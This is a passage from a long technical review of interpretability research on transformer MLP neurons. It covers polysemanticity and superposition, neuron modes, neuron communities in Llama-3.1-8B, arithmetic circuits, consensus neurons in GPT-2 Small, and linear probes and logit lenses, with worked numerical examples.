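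The second test grouped each neuron's firings by their role in the network. The researchers traced which earlier neurons caused each firing and how later neurons used the output, then clustered the resulting small circuits. Each cluster, called a mode, contains firings with the same causes and effects. A mode can include firings on very different texts, and the same word can trigger firings that belong to different modes.

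Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for the overwhelming share of their causal effect. The others had a few modes. For example, one neuron that responds to Colorado also has a rare tornado mode. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Counting effects instead of firings can change whether a neuron seems to have one job or several. Suppose that 80% of a neuron's firings belong to mode A and 20% to mode B, and that a firing in B has a tenth of the effect of one in A. Mode B's share of the total effect is (0.2 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1), or 2.4%, so the neuron looks almost pure even though a fifth of its firings belong to B. Counting effects is more relevant to the model's usual behaviour, but a mode that matters on one text in a million would add almost nothing to the total. The number of modes also depends on how similar two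 circuits must be to fall into the same cluster.

In the third test, a judge model used the descriptions that AI agents had written for the neurons to predict whether each neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the researchers compared passages that fired the neuron with random text. This shows that the descriptions are informative, but random text is an easy comparison. A neuron that fires only on tennis could pass with the label "sport", because most random passages aren't about sport, so passages about football would make a harder test.

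An accurate judge can also raise many false alarms when the neuron rarely fires. Suppose that a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and that the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages that fire it and 5% of those that don't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly identify 95 of the 100 that fire the neuron, but it would also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 that don't. Fewer than 2% of the passages it flagged would actually fire the neuron.

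The researchers also had a model use the description to simulate the neuron token by token where its activation was high. They put the simulated values in place of the real ones and measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron this repaired:

share restored = (L_ablated − L_simulated) / (L_ablated − L_ceiling).

Each L is the model's loss under one condition, and L_ceiling is the loss after as much of the damage as possible is repaired. The average result was 73%. For example, suppose the normal loss is 1.98, ablation raises it to 2.10, the ceiling is 2.00 and the simulation gives 2.027. The share restored is 0.073/0.10, or 73%, although the simulation repairs only 61% of the total damage.

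Simulation is more demanding than detection because the description has to predict where in a passage the neuron fires and how strongly. A description that gets the topic right but the individual words wrong should score poorly. The score still applies only to strong activations, and a description could reach 73% while missing a rare mode. Tigges and colleagues found that the model depended more on stronger activations, and that they could describe those activations more precisely.

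### Larger models and routed tokens

All of these measurements come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how the first of them changes with model size in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Of these, 17 were dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole MLP layer. The study fixed the permitted increase in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

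In all four dense families the necessary share of neurons fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
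| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of this increase may come from the choice of budget. Larger models usually have a lower baseline loss, so a budget of 2.9% allows them a smaller absolute rise (0.058 for a loss of 2, compared with 0.087 for a loss of 3). The numbers also don't measure whether each neuron has one job. They matter for explaining a whole prediction, because even if every neuron had a perfect label, a complete account of one token in the largest Gemma model could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. Explaining one behaviour takes far fewer. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

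When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the rule that Tigges and colleagues had used kept about 18% of Qwen3.6's active neurons, compared with 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts alone. Ranking all active neurons together instead of layer by layer lowered the share from 18% to 12%. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than the 7.8% figure suggests.

Expert neurons seem unusually selective on the tokens that the router sends them, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. But the routing itself can create this appearance. If a router sent one expert only punctuation, every neuron in that expert would appear to specialise in punctuation. To check for this, the study regrouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for clustering similar vectors, in two mixture-of-experts models. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so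 much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens. The study didn't include this check for Qwen3.6, where the effect may be weaker because the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

### Ordinary and unusual text

The choice of text may matter as much as the choice of model. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which prompts and documents Tigges and colleagues used, and points out that people study the inside of models partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour. Descriptions that work on familiar text could fail on the inputs that cause such behaviour. The suggested tests include random strings of words, tokens known to make models malfunction, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Another is to invent a random process, show the model a series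 of observations from it, and ask for the next one, which would require the model to learn a pattern that wasn't in its training data.

This request for evidence doesn't show that the descriptions fail on such text. But the tests are worth running because BERT's units seemed to have different meanings in different corpora. testingthewaters also proposes a useful standard, that an explanation should help us predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. For example, labelling a neuron "French text" adds little if anyone can see that the prompt is in French.

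### Superposition in the stream and in the neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical, well-trained transformer uses something like superposition in the residual stream but not among its MLP neurons. The claim covers models near the limit of how much information they can store, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need compression anywhere.

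Linsefors argues that a model that used superposition everywhere would have too much noise from interference. The residual stream also needs compression much more than an MLP layer does, because it has fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons and carries the outputs of many layers. Some neurons could in principle remove the noise, but this error correction would probably use more neurons than superposition saved.

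The fourth reason rests on adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, from Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters*. VPD breaks a model's weights into simple subcomponents, only a few of which the model needs on any given input. Linsefors notes that VPD found fewer MLP subcomponents in use than there are MLP neurons. If the neurons stored many extra features, one would expect a larger number. But VPD may have missed rarely used subcomponents, and a low count doesn't establish that each subcomponent corresponds to one neuron, because a few features can still be spread over several neurons, as in the example with (2, 1) and (1, 2).

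Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) gives direct evidence for the claim about the stream. It examines a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a stream of 256 dimensions. The token "IN" has its largest direct connection to "utions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection can only make predictions worse. Learning it would not help a model that could set every connection separately. The connection probably exists because thousands of tokens have to share 256 dimensions, which makes some unwanted connections unavoidable. The study replaced the MLP neurons with transcoder features, so it doesn't test the other half of Linsefors's claim.

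Memorised facts are the strongest reason to doubt that half. *StefanHex's Shortform* gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model has to combine "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport" to arrive at basketball, but "Michael" and "Phelps" should lead to swimming. Each fact resembles an AND gate, which gives an output only when all its inputs are present. A model that knows more facts than it has neurons would have to compute more AND gates than it has neurons, which is a standard example of computation in superposition.

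Linsefors doesn't accept that a model needs superposition to store more facts than it has neurons. The model could instead use general neurons in combination. For example, a single neuron that promotes "basketball" could serve hundreds of players if other neurons recognised something the players had in common. Researchers could test whether models mostly do this by checking whether the neurons that a fact depends on have jobs related to that fact.

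### The case for dictionary features

The best evidence that people find dictionary features clearer than neurons comes from three psychophysics experiments (controlled tests of human perception) in *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues. The experiments used image networks and had 560 participants. People found features learned from a whole layer's activations easier to interpret than single neurons, particularly in the deepest layers. These features also contributed more to the networks' decisions.

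Bricken and colleagues found a similar result in a one-layer language model. A human rater scored the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability and the median dictionary feature 12 out of 14.

Neither result settles the current dispute. Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's deep layers to its architecture, so dictionary features could have a smaller advantage in networks without those architectural problems. A one-layer language model may also have less orderly neurons than a deep one. The raters in Bricken and colleagues' study judged whether a set of examples made sense. This doesn't identify the parts that a network computes with, because a dictionary can produce clear categories that the network never uses separately.

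Dictionaries have also found features that examining each neuron alone would have missed, even in a layer where the neurons were already well understood. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps between the orientations covered by the known neurons. The autoencoders also separated some polysemantic neurons into clearer features.

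When a curve's orientation lies between the preferences of two neurons, both fire partially, and later layers can read the orientation from the pair. A sparse autoencoder can give this combination its own feature. Two analysts who agree on every activation and weight might still disagree about whether this extra feature is a missing detector or just two ordinary neurons working together.

### Disagreements about facts and about categories

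A neuron that responds to both cats and cars raises the same difficulty. StefanHex points out that both have two circles above a line at the front of a four-limbed object that moves forwards. This category is odd to a person, but it is coherent. If people already grouped cats and cars together like this, they would call the neuron monosemantic. Similarly, no one calls a cat neuron polysemantic because it responds to kittens, lions and drawings of Garfield.

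How many things a neuron responds to depends partly on human categories. No experiment can determine whether "iy" and "do it yourself" are one thing or two, or whether a 90% score is better than an 80% score for a more narrowly defined job. Tigges and colleagues largely avoid this problem by counting modes first and treating similarity of meaning as a secondary question. They ask whether the network handles two texts alike instead of whether the texts are alike, though the analyst still has to decide how similar the handling must be.

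Several other disagreements are about facts. Researchers can observe whether a neuron's meanings appear one after another in neighbouring steps during training, and they can retrain a network to see whether the same concepts share a neuron again. If recursive generalisation is right, the new network's combinations should usually make sense too, even if they differ from the original ones. Researchers can also test whether descriptions fail on jailbreaks, whether routing explains why neurons in Qwen3.6 are selective, and whether neurons that recall unrelated facts are common.

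It may also be possible to find a network's own units without starting from human concepts. StefanHex describes experiments that push a model's activations in different directions and measure how the output changes. The researchers summarised the response with a number p, where p = 2 means the model doesn't treat the tested directions as special. The model didn't treat random directions as special, but dictionary features and directions used to steer models gave a p of about 2.3. The difference is statistically significant, but StefanHex expects the model's true features to score higher. One weakness of the measure is that directions chosen purely to maximise p turn out to be pathological.

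The evidence so far favours Cammarata's view that many neurons once dismissed as arbitrary mixtures have understandable roles. The evidence that recursive generalisation explains nearly all the remaining mixtures is weaker, particularly in language models. It comes mainly from his own observations, and his audit of Qwen3-32B is preliminary. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

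### Examining a doubtful neuron

An analyst can investigate a particular neuron without settling the general dispute. Suppose a gated neuron's strongest examples include chess games, articles about monarchs, mattress advertisements and baseball reports. Splitting the neuron's firings in four ways shows whether these examples reflect separate jobs.

1. **By pole.** The analyst first separates positive from negative activations. For a gated neuron it is better to separate all four combinations of signs that its gate value and second value can have. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, provide a tool that displays examples for each combination, and they report that the functions sometimes differ considerably. Suppose that the baseball reports all turn out to be negative. They then need their own description, and the other three topics remain.

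2. **By strength.** Within each pole, the analyst draws random examples from every band of activation and measures how much the neuron affects the model in each band. If the mattress advertisements appear only among weak activations with almost no effect, they may be a minor offshoot. The analyst should still record them, since an effect that is small on average can be large in a particular text.

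3. **By cause.** The analyst uses attribution to find which earlier neurons and attention heads drove each firing, then groups firings with similar causes. Chess firings might depend on neurons that detect chess notation, and monarch firings on neurons that detect royal titles. Ablating the chess neurons should then silence the neuron on chess games but not on articles about monarchs.

4. **By effect.** Finally, the analyst ablates the neuron itself in each group and compares the changes in the model's later neurons and predictions. The write vector is the same every time, so any difference must come from what else is in the residual stream and from how later components respond. If ablation makes "queen" less likely in both groups, a better description of the neuron is that it predicts "queen". The mattress advertisements would fit as well, since "queen" is a mattress size.

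The last two splits can give four different results:

| Causes | Effects | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | One job |
| Different | Same | One output with several triggers, like the "queen" neuron |
| Same | Different | One detector that later components use in different ways |
| Different | Different | Several jobs, at least in the texts examined |

Only the last row clearly supports calling the neuron polysemantic. Even then, the neuron may rarely do both jobs at the same time. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Later layers can often use the rest of the stream to identify which job is relevant.

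If copies of the model from earlier in training are available, the analyst can also look for how the neuron acquired a second job. A neuron that detected royal titles, then the chess queen, and then chess in general would fit recursive generalisation. If the responses to chess and royalty had appeared independently, with no shared word or intermediate meaning, superposition would be a better explanation. The neuron could also be part of a group whose members can be interpreted only together.

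## Finding neurons that work as a group

In English, the word after "an" must begin with a vowel sound. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons that help Llama-3.1-8B follow this rule. Removing any one of them barely changed the model's predictions, but removing all six together drastically changed most of them. Testing these neurons one at a time would therefore miss their combined effect.

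### How neurons combine

Whether removing a single neuron has a visible effect depends on how the group combines. Suppose that neurons A and B each output 0 or 1 and that a later part of the network reads both:

| A | B | Both required: ReLU(A + B − 1) | Either enough: 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B) | B vetoes A: ReLU(A − B) | Sum: A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
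| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, both neurons are on. Removing one of them reduces the result to zero if both are required, has no effect if either is enough, and makes the result larger if the removed neuron was vetoing the other.

When several neurons support the same result, an arrangement called voting, their contributions add up, but the sum is harder to recognise once the model converts it into a probability. Suppose three neurons each add 3 to the logit of the right word, and its only rival starts 2 ahead. With all three neurons, the right word leads by 7 and has a probability of 99.9%. Its probability falls to 98.2% without one of them, 73% without two, and 12% without all three. The neurons contribute equally, but removing only one barely changes the probability because it was already close to its maximum.

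Neurons can also work in successive steps. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) showed that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by first adding 6 and 8 and then converting 14 into February. Removing either step makes the answer wrong, but that would also happen if both were inputs to a single calculation. An analyst can distinguish the two cases by removing the neurons that do the addition and restoring the sum by hand. If the correct answer returns, those neurons mattered only because they produced the sum.

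Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for three of these arrangements in GPT-2 Small, which they call AND, OR and ADDER gates. They studied connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers, not single neurons. One task was to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing one input of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one input of an OR gate did little damage. Removing two inputs of an ADDER gate did much more damage than removing one. AND gates typically joined components with different functions, while OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, which suggests that those components are backups for each other.

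Most searches for important components remove parts of a working model. This can miss an OR gate, because neither input seems necessary while the other remains. The opposite method runs the model on an altered prompt and restores the original activations piece by piece. It finds both inputs of an OR gate but can miss an AND gate, because restoring only one input has no effect. Chen and colleagues therefore ran both searches and classified a connection as AND if only removal found it, OR if only restoration found it, and ADDER if both did. This classification has no category for a veto, and it is reliable only if the two searches are about equally strict, because a stricter restoration search would make some ADDER connections look like AND.

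These tests are practical once an analyst has a short list of candidates. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, which form about 105 billion pairs, so nobody can test every combination.

### Neuron community discovery

Shilov and colleagues narrowed the search by looking for neurons that repeatedly matter on the same prompts. They used ten million prompts, half of them from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical texts. They also added about half a million prompts chosen for particular behaviours, such as answering quiz questions and continuing computer code. For each prompt x they scored every neuron at the last token position by

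score = |h · ∂log p(ŷ | x)/∂h|,

where h is the neuron's activation and ŷ is the model's most likely next token. An activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.3 give a score of 0.6. The absolute value means that a neuron working against the prediction can score as highly as one supporting it. The researchers kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 neurons per prompt. They left out the last two layers, where the attributions seemed to be spread over more neurons.

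They then built a graph linking neurons that often made this list together. Neurons that matter on many prompts will often appear together by chance, so the strength of a link is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the actual count exceeds the expected one. If two neurons each make the list on 1% of ten million prompts, they should appear together about 1,000 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. A link needs a z-score of at least 8, which in this example takes about 1,250 joint appearances. It also needs at least five joint appearances, because two neurons that rarely make the list can reach a high z-score after only two or three.

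The Leiden algorithm divides the graph into groups, or communities. It scores each group by adding up the links inside it and subtracting a penalty γ for every pair of neurons. Suppose neuron A has links of 300 to both B and C, and B and C have a link of 100. With γ = 128, a group of all three scores 700 − 3 × 128 = 316, while A and B alone score 300 − 128 = 172, so the algorithm keeps the three together. With γ = 256, the scores are −68 and 44, so it splits them. No single γ suited every behaviour, so the researchers pooled the groups from six values between 32 and 1,024. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which made the list on more than 20% of prompts, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

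Two neurons can matter on the same prompts without contributing to the same computation. The researchers therefore tested the groups on about ten million new prompts. In the table, C is the group, S is a set of layers that contain some of its members, and p is the model's normal distribution for the next token. Every ablation sets activations to zero at the last token position, and only in the layers of S:

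| Test | Neurons set to zero | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The group | KL(p ‖ p without C) ≥ 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons except the group and the always-on neurons | KL(p ‖ p with only C kept) ≤ 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons except the always-on neurons | KL(p ‖ p without S) ≥ 0.7 |

A group has to pass all three tests on the same prompt with the same set of layers. The layer necessity test rules out cases where the layers contribute nothing to a prediction, because an analyst could then keep any group, remove everything else and still get the same result.

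The thresholds allow fairly large changes. If the model normally gives one of two words a probability of 90%, a group still counts as sufficient when that probability falls to about 62%. It counts as necessary only if removing it lowers the probability to about 34% or less. Sufficiency applies only to the chosen layers, because all attention layers and the MLP layers outside S keep working. Setting neurons to zero can exaggerate their importance by removing a nearly constant signal, as in Yavuz's test on capital cities. Keeping the always-on neurons probably reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

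### Six neurons for one grammatical rule

The group for "an" has six neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. It passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an". This shows that the group is specific to "an", but it may still fail on most prompts that end in "an". To test this, Shilov and colleagues drew 8,000 such prompts without first checking whether the group passed on them.

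| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Mean change in probability of the usual top word |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove everything except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The model's usual top word had an average probability of 0.57, so a change of 0.42 is very large. Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, and on most of these prompts the model needed only ten of them. For example, the model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but without the group its top choice is "crucial". Removing the group has much less effect in a set phrase such as "to give you an", where the model can predict "example" without it.

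The researchers also tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed. The other neurons in these layers stayed at zero, except for the always-on ones:

| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
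| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron is the strongest, since it restores most of the prediction by itself. But removing it from the full group changes almost nothing, because the neurons in layers 5 and 12 can largely replace it. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, in which neurons contribute unequally and several different combinations are enough to restore the prediction. The group isn't a pure OR gate, because most of its neurons can't restore the prediction alone.

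Other groups depend on one member. A group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 copies names from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the model predicts "Delta" where the filename should come next, but without the group it predicts "location". Removing one layer 23 neuron from the group raises the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A list of a group's members therefore doesn't show which ones are essential.

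### What the groups do and how much they explain

The groups cover grammar, word endings, formatting, copying, arithmetic and the probabilities of individual words. These examples show the model's top prediction before and after removal of the group:

| Function | Neurons | Layers | End of prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | 9 | "five envelopes so that there" | are | is |
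| Detect plural "-s" | 9 | 7 | "Finally, some NGOs" | are | leaders |
| Detect adverbial "-ly" | 8 | 2 | "two independent normally" | distributed | variables |
| Close parentheses | 32 | 8 | "class Solution(object" | ): | : |
| Choose "st", "nd" or "rd" | 21 | 9 | "Last updated date: 22" | nd | th |
| Multiplication | 42 | 4 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 | 43 |
| Complete "each other" | 6 | 5 | "come together to help" | each | their |
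| Suppress "fraction" | 2 | 1 | "we could conceivably give" | fractions (21%) | fractions (74%) |

In the plural example, after the removal, the model seems to treat "NGOs" as "NGO", since "some NGO leaders" is a natural phrase. The last group suppresses a word that becomes much more likely without it.

The researchers had a language model classify 5,281 groups found with γ = 256 to see how common each kind of behaviour is. Common phrases made up 42.3% of the groups and token suppression 19.5%. Grammar made up 2.9%, but these groups covered 15.3% of the explained prompts because rules such as "an" before a vowel apply often. Retrieval and computation, which include copying and arithmetic, accounted for 3.7% of groups and 2.9% of prompts. The labels may be wrong or too broad, and the researchers present them only as an illustration.

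On 10.3% of new prompts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. The figure was 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. Groups of at most 16 neurons covered 6.7% of prompts in at least one layer. "Explained" here means that a few neurons can stand in for the rest of the MLP neurons in those layers, not that anyone knows how the model arrived at the whole prediction.

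Some of this coverage could be due to chance, because the researchers tested thousands of groups in many combinations of layers. To get a baseline, they shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, which preserved the groups' sizes and layers. For groups that came from one million prompts, the real ones covered 9.9% of prompts and the shuffled ones about 3%. This baseline is for one layer, so it isn't comparable with the 3.3% for twelve layers. When the researchers selected neurons by the size of their activations alone, rather than by attribution score, coverage was 2.5–2.7%, no better than for shuffled groups.

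The method looks only at the last token position, so it misses groups that work across several positions. In "2+5=", some neurons might process the 2 and the 5 where they appear, while others add them at the equals sign. The method also puts each neuron in only one group for a given value of γ, although a neuron may take part in several computations. Pooling the groups from all six values allows some overlap. Frequent behaviours are easier to find than rare ones, and the results depend on the texts used to build the graph. Small groups might therefore explain more than the reported 10.3%. All these results come from Llama-3.1-8B, so the method may work better or worse on other models.

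### Two accounts of arithmetic

Addition is a useful test case because researchers had already studied the neurons involved in detail. Feucht and colleagues found directions in Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream that carry the answer to an addition problem. They then selected the 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, whose write vectors point substantially in those directions. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on additions of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Setting all the layer's other neurons to zero only reduced accuracy to 86%, and most of the new errors involved two large numbers.

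The neurons form six clusters, which track the sum with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A cluster with period T represents a sum n as an angle of 360° × n/T, so sums that differ by T have the same angle. For 18 + 4 = 22, the angles for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 are 0°, 144°, 72° and 36°. Each neuron adds an arrow to its cluster's circle, scaled by its activation, and together the arrows point to the correct angle. Using several periods makes the answer more precise. When the researchers removed just the two neurons with period 2, probability shifted to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity, such as 21 or 23 instead of 22.

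Some individual neurons also require two inputs at once. In questions about the time of day, one neuron's gate opens when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its other read vector responds when the number of added hours leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron multiplies the two values, so it activates strongly for six hours after 15:00, but not when only one condition holds. In questions about hours, weekdays or months, about 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs between their two read vectors in this way. In plain addition, all of them read both numbers through both vectors.

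The model uses almost the same neurons for dates and times as for plain addition. Copying the answer directions from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Copying those from "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to make it answer 14, or sometimes 114. This is strong evidence that the model computes an ordinary sum before converting it into a month. Even when the model got a question about months wrong, copying the directions from that question into an addition problem produced the right sum 63% of the time.

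In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) described arithmetic in the closely related Llama 3 8B as a "bag of heuristics". They selected 200 important neurons in each of 16 layers for each of the four basic operations, and matched 91% of them to simple patterns. One neuron fires on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and promotes the numbers in that range. For "226 − 68 =", this neuron and many others each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and the small increases add up.

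To test whether these patterns matter, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons that matched a given pattern. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. It didn't fall further partly because other patterns still supported the right answer. Problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, so a shortage of these neurons didn't cause the mistakes. But on the problems it got wrong, they gave the right answer slightly less total support.

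The figures of 28 and 3,200 neurons are compatible. The 28 are enough only within layer 18, while the neurons in every other layer keep working. The 3,200 are spread over half the model's layers and include neurons that help turn a sum into an output token. The same neuron could also appear in both accounts. For example, one that fires when a sum ends in 2 matches a simple pattern and could also belong to the cluster with period 10.

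Researchers still disagree about how organised the computation is. The copying experiments support a reusable addition mechanism, because they correctly predict answers on tasks as different as numbers and months. A loose collection of patterns for number problems might not transfer so well. But when Feucht and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by altering only the angles, they had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal. Other parts of the model probably contribute too, as the bag-of-heuristics explanation would suggest.

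Shilov and colleagues found an addition group of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 without searching for arithmetic. In a separate check, they ranked the neurons in layer 18 by average attribution on arithmetic prompts. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 neurons for plain addition and 14 of the 15 for weekdays. An analyst who relied only on this top 40 would therefore miss over a third of the neurons for plain addition.

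### Consensus and exception neurons in GPT-2

Neurons can also appear to work together when one of them only reflects the others' activity. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, found seven "consensus" neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small that fire on most tokens. An eighth, the "exception" neuron 2123, fires on 0.5% of tokens when all seven are active and 94.7% when none is. Balogh tested 1,000 random sets of seven frequently firing neurons and one rare one, and none showed as large a difference between these two rates.

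Neuron 2123 indicates when the layer matters most, but it doesn't control what the layer does. The ablations don't support interpreting this pattern as a veto, or as a switch that turns on special processing when the consensus fails. Setting the neuron to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, and forcing it on had no measurable effect. Removing the whole layer raised perplexity by 43.3% when no consensus neuron was active and by 10.1% when all seven were.

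In April 2026, Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, expanded this into a scheme of 27 named neurons. Besides the seven consensus neurons, it has 20 that are active to varying degrees in exceptional cases:

| Neurons | Proposed function | Share of output size | Change in perplexity when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 core | Promote common words such as "the" and "in" | 54% | +0.2% |
| 10 differentiators | Suppress wrong candidates | 23% | +1.3% |
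| 5 specialists | Detect paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% | −0.3% |

The core neurons produce more than half of the output but matter far less than the differentiators, so the size of a group's output is a poor guide to its importance. Removing all 20 neurons raised perplexity by only 2.1%. The other 3,000 or so neurons in the layer remain unexplained.

Balogh concludes that the layer is counterproductive when at least five consensus neurons are active, because it then lowers the average probability of the correct next token. But the earlier ablation showed that removing the layer raises perplexity even when all seven are active. The layer can lower the average probability and still improve perplexity, because perplexity rises sharply when a correct token has a very low probability. Suppose the layer changes the probabilities of two correct tokens from 0.90 and 0.01 to 0.80 and 0.05.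 Their average falls from 0.455 to 0.425, but perplexity improves from 10.5 to 5. Skipping the layer when at least five consensus neurons are active could therefore make the model worse by perplexity, the usual measure.

The same study suggests that analysts should be careful with neurons that score highly on almost every prompt. For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh used a gradient-based method to find the 20 neurons in the layer that seemed most responsible for the answer. On average, 7.3 of them were among the 27 named neurons, and several appeared for nearly every fact. Removing the top 20 raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points, so they were not storing the facts. Shilov and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by setting aside always-on neurons before testing their groups.

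The consensus pattern may be specific to GPT-2 Small. Balogh didn't find it in layer 11 of GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large. But layer 11 is the last layer only in the small model, and *Darkness Visible* predicts that larger models will have the pattern in their last layers. Balogh has not yet tested this prediction.

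## Reading a concept at each layer

To follow a concept through the layers, an analyst can take the residual stream after each block and translate it into something a person can read. A linear probe gives a yes-or-no answer about one concept, and a lens gives a ranked list of words:

| Method | Formula at a given layer | What the analyst has to fit or measure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | σ(v·h + c) | v and c, from labelled examples |
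| Logit lens | softmax(U·norm(h)) | Nothing |
| Tuned lens | softmax(U·norm(A·h + b)) | A and b, from the model's own predictions |
| Jacobian lens | softmax(U·norm(J·h)) | J, from gradients averaged over many texts |

Here h is the stream's vector at one token position, U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the model's final rescaling. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a single score into a probability, and softmax turns a list of logits into probabilities that add up to 1. v, c, A, b and J are different at each layer.

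### Linear probes

To train a probe, the analyst collects texts with and without the concept, records h for each text at one layer, and fits v and c so that the result is close to 1 when the concept is present. Suppose v = (1, −2) and c = 0.5. A stream of (3, 1) has a score of 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. A stream of (1, 1) has a score of −0.5, which gives 0.38. The analyst trains a probe at every layer in this way and plots the accuracy on new texts against depth.

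A linear probe works only if some direction separates the two kinds of text, and sometimes none does. Suppose a concept is present when exactly one of two coordinates is 1, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) have it while (0, 0) and (1, 1) don't. No straight line separates these pairs, so a linear probe fails. A single MLP layer can compute whether the concept is present and write the result along one direction, so that a linear probe on the next layer succeeds. A sudden rise in accuracy can therefore mean that a layer has made information that was already there readable by a linear probe.

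A probe's high accuracy can also be misleading. If the stream has 4,096 dimensions and the analyst has 1,000 examples, a probe can almost always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so only its accuracy on new texts is informative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists probing among several methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scan study in which a standard analysis linked activity in a dead salmon to social emotions. An untrained language model still passes on information about its input words, which might be enough for a probe to detect French. Training the same probe on an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the accuracy depends on what the model has learned.

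A probe's direction is less informative than its accuracy. If the stream is (1, 1) for texts with the concept and (−1, −1) for other texts, the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) separate them equally well. Two probes from neighbouring layers can therefore point in different directions even if the concept's representation hasn't changed.

There may also be no single layer where a concept appears. In the self-published study *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, Henry (2026) measured how clearly 17 concepts, including negation and sentiment, separated from their opposites at different depths. In 76.3% of concept-model pairs, the concept formed in more than one region of the network.

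### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, converts the stream at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if it came from the final layer. Unlike a probe, it needs no training and doesn't require the analyst to choose a concept in advance.

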